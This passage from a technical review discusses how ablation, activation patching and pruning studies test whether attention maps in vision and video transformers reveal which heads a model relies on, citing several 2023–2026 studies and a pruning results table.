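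Activation patching could then determine L8H10's share of the effect. One would run the model on the original X-ray, replace only L8H10's output with its output for the painted-out version, and measure how far the probabilities move towards those for the painted-out version. If painting out the text changes the diagnosis but patching this head does not, other parts of the model must carry the signal, which would be proper evidence for duplication.

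### Heads whose removal did matter

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, measured the effects of switching heads off before looking at the attention maps. They used a vision transformer of the same shape as ViT-Base/16 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, half of which the model predicted especially well and half especially badly. They zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class, among other measures. They could also zero only part of a head's weight table, such as the attention between the CLS token and the patches.

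One photograph showed an overskirt, but the model's top two predictions were kinds of fence. Switching off one head in the last layer sharply raised the probability of the correct class. Zeroing only that head's attention between the CLS token and the patches also raised it, but zeroing the rest of its attention did not. The head's attention map was bright on the fences in the background. In this case, the map and the intervention both indicate that the head was passing on misleading information from the background.

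For another photograph, the model correctly predicted "sunglass" but also gave "jersey" a high probability. The CLS token attended to the face in the same head that had attended to the fences in the earlier photograph, and switching that head off lowered the probability of "sunglass". In another last-layer head, the CLS token attended to the jersey, and switching that head off raised the probability of "sunglass".

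These are convincing examples of an attention map showing what a head contributes. But Li and colleagues found them by looking for heads with large effects, so the examples don't show how often a head with an equally clear map has no effect. Both heads were also in the last layer, where no later head can make up for their loss, while L8H10 has four layers after it.

Li and colleagues also found a likely case of duplication. One head in the second layer makes every patch attend to the patch above it. Switching it off changed that layer's output considerably but hardly affected the final predictions. They suggest that a head in the third layer, which does much the same, compensates for the loss. They didn't test this by switching off both heads together, and they acknowledge that testing one head at a time can't detect such interactions.

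A large effect from switching off a head can also be misleading. One of the two most important heads in their model was a first-layer head that mattered because of the CLS token's attention to itself. In the first layer, the CLS token is the same for every image, so its value vector is constant. Setting this attention to zero removes a nearly constant vector that later layers were trained to receive, which could ruin predictions without removing any information about the image. Mean ablation would have largely avoided this problem.

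Removing a head can also improve a model on average. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) switched off the 144 heads in a CLIP image encoder one at a time and measured how well the model matched images with text. The best single removal raised average recall, the share of correct matches the model retrieved, by up to 1.2%. Choosing the best of 144 removals somewhat exaggerates the gain, but removing all the individually harmful heads together improved the results further on several test sets.

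### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A vision transformer could represent stamped text without using it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something similar in a much simpler setting. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 to count one to ten black shapes on a white grid until it made no mistakes on the test images. They then compared what a linear probe could decode from a token with what happened when they patched the whole token, rather than a single head.

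In one pair of images, the first showed two objects, A and B, and the second showed only A. Copying B's token from the first image's run into the second's changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying A's token had the same effect, although A was present in both images. A's token evidently contained some information about the total by then, even though probes could not yet reliably recover the count from it.

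In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching these tokens no longer changed the answer. This is partly because the classifier uses only the CLS token. Even so, it clearly shows that a token can contain information that has no effect on the output.

The CLS token is a better comparison for the chest X-ray study. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from it about 90% of the time, but patching it changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers was still copying information from the image patches into the CLS token, which would overwrite the patched count. If so, a null result in the middle layers can mean that the model gets the information again later. They report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of artificial images.

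### Do entropy, peak or distance pick out the heads that matter?

To find out whether a head's entropy, peak and attention distance show how much an image classifier relies on it, one would have to switch off each head and compare the effects with those statistics. None of these studies reports that comparison. Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off only the heads with the most extreme values. Buratti and colleagues found that more concentrated heads tended to give more faithful maps (a correlation of 0.37 to 0.39), but that doesn't show how switching off a head affects the model.

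Li and colleagues' results are mixed. The other of their two most important heads was a first-layer head in which every patch attends to itself. For an image they examined closely, this head had the lowest entropy of all 144 heads. But they computed entropy from the average attention at each distance from a patch, so it reflects locality more than the usual entropy does. Other heads with a similar but weaker pattern were much less important.

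Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, let training select the heads to keep. Each head has a score that starts out random, and a soft mask gives more weight to heads with higher scores. Training adjusts the scores together with the model and gradually sharpens the mask until a chosen number of heads remains. Despite the title, the statistics of the attention maps don't select the heads. The researchers use the maps to describe the heads that remain.

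The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the Base size of DINOv2, averaged over three runs. "Distilled" models learned to reproduce the full model's internal vectors, and "fine-tuned" ones learned from the class labels.

| Heads kept | Fine-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58.8% | 73.0% |
| 12 | 64.3% | 77.5% |
| 24 | 74.8% | 80.6% |
| 48 | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| All 144 | 84.1% | – |

With 96 heads pruned and a third of its heads left, the distilled model was only about two points less accurate than the full one. But the rest of the network kept learning during pruning, so it could adapt to the missing heads. Switching off the same heads in the original model, without further training, might reduce accuracy much more. The table also has no row for randomly chosen heads, so we can't tell how much the choice of heads helped.

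In the images Książek and colleagues examined, some of the remaining heads highlighted only single outlying tokens. When they kept just six heads, the selection favoured heads of this kind. They suggest that these tokens may hold information about the whole image because the DINOv2 model they used has no registers, but they say this needs further testing. If so, a sharp peak can indicate a head the model depends on, even when the patch under the peak shows nothing relevant.

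In the most systematic comparison, *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) studied four video transformers with 384 heads each. In each of 3,000 trials, they switched off a random quarter of the heads using mean ablation. They defined a head's importance as the average loss of accuracy in the trials in which it was switched off. For the V-JEPA model, they then tried to predict importance from ten properties of each head, including its attention distance and the structure of its weights.

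The two best predictors of a head's importance were short spatial attention distance and how much switching off the head changed the tokens after the next MLP. Measuring the second already requires an intervention. Even with several properties combined, the predictions correlated only modestly with actual importance. Spatial attention distance also helped in the other three models, but the usefulness of the other properties varied between models.

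Switching off groups of heads gave a stronger result. Accuracy on a ten-class action test fell by 34.3 percentage points when the 25% of V-JEPA's heads with the highest individual importance were switched off, and by 43.6 points when the 25% with the shortest spatial attention distances were switched off. Yang and colleagues explain that local heads pass information across the image in small steps over many layers, so they contribute more together than their individual scores suggest.

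Yang and colleagues then restored these local heads with a fixed attention pattern that depended only on the relative positions of the patches, not on the video, and this recovered 56% of the lost accuracy. Much of what these heads contribute therefore doesn't depend on where they attend in a particular video, and their attention maps would look much the same for every video. How far this applies to image classifiers is uncertain, especially since the researchers trained a new linear classifier after each ablation, so they measured what information remained, not what an existing classifier relied on.
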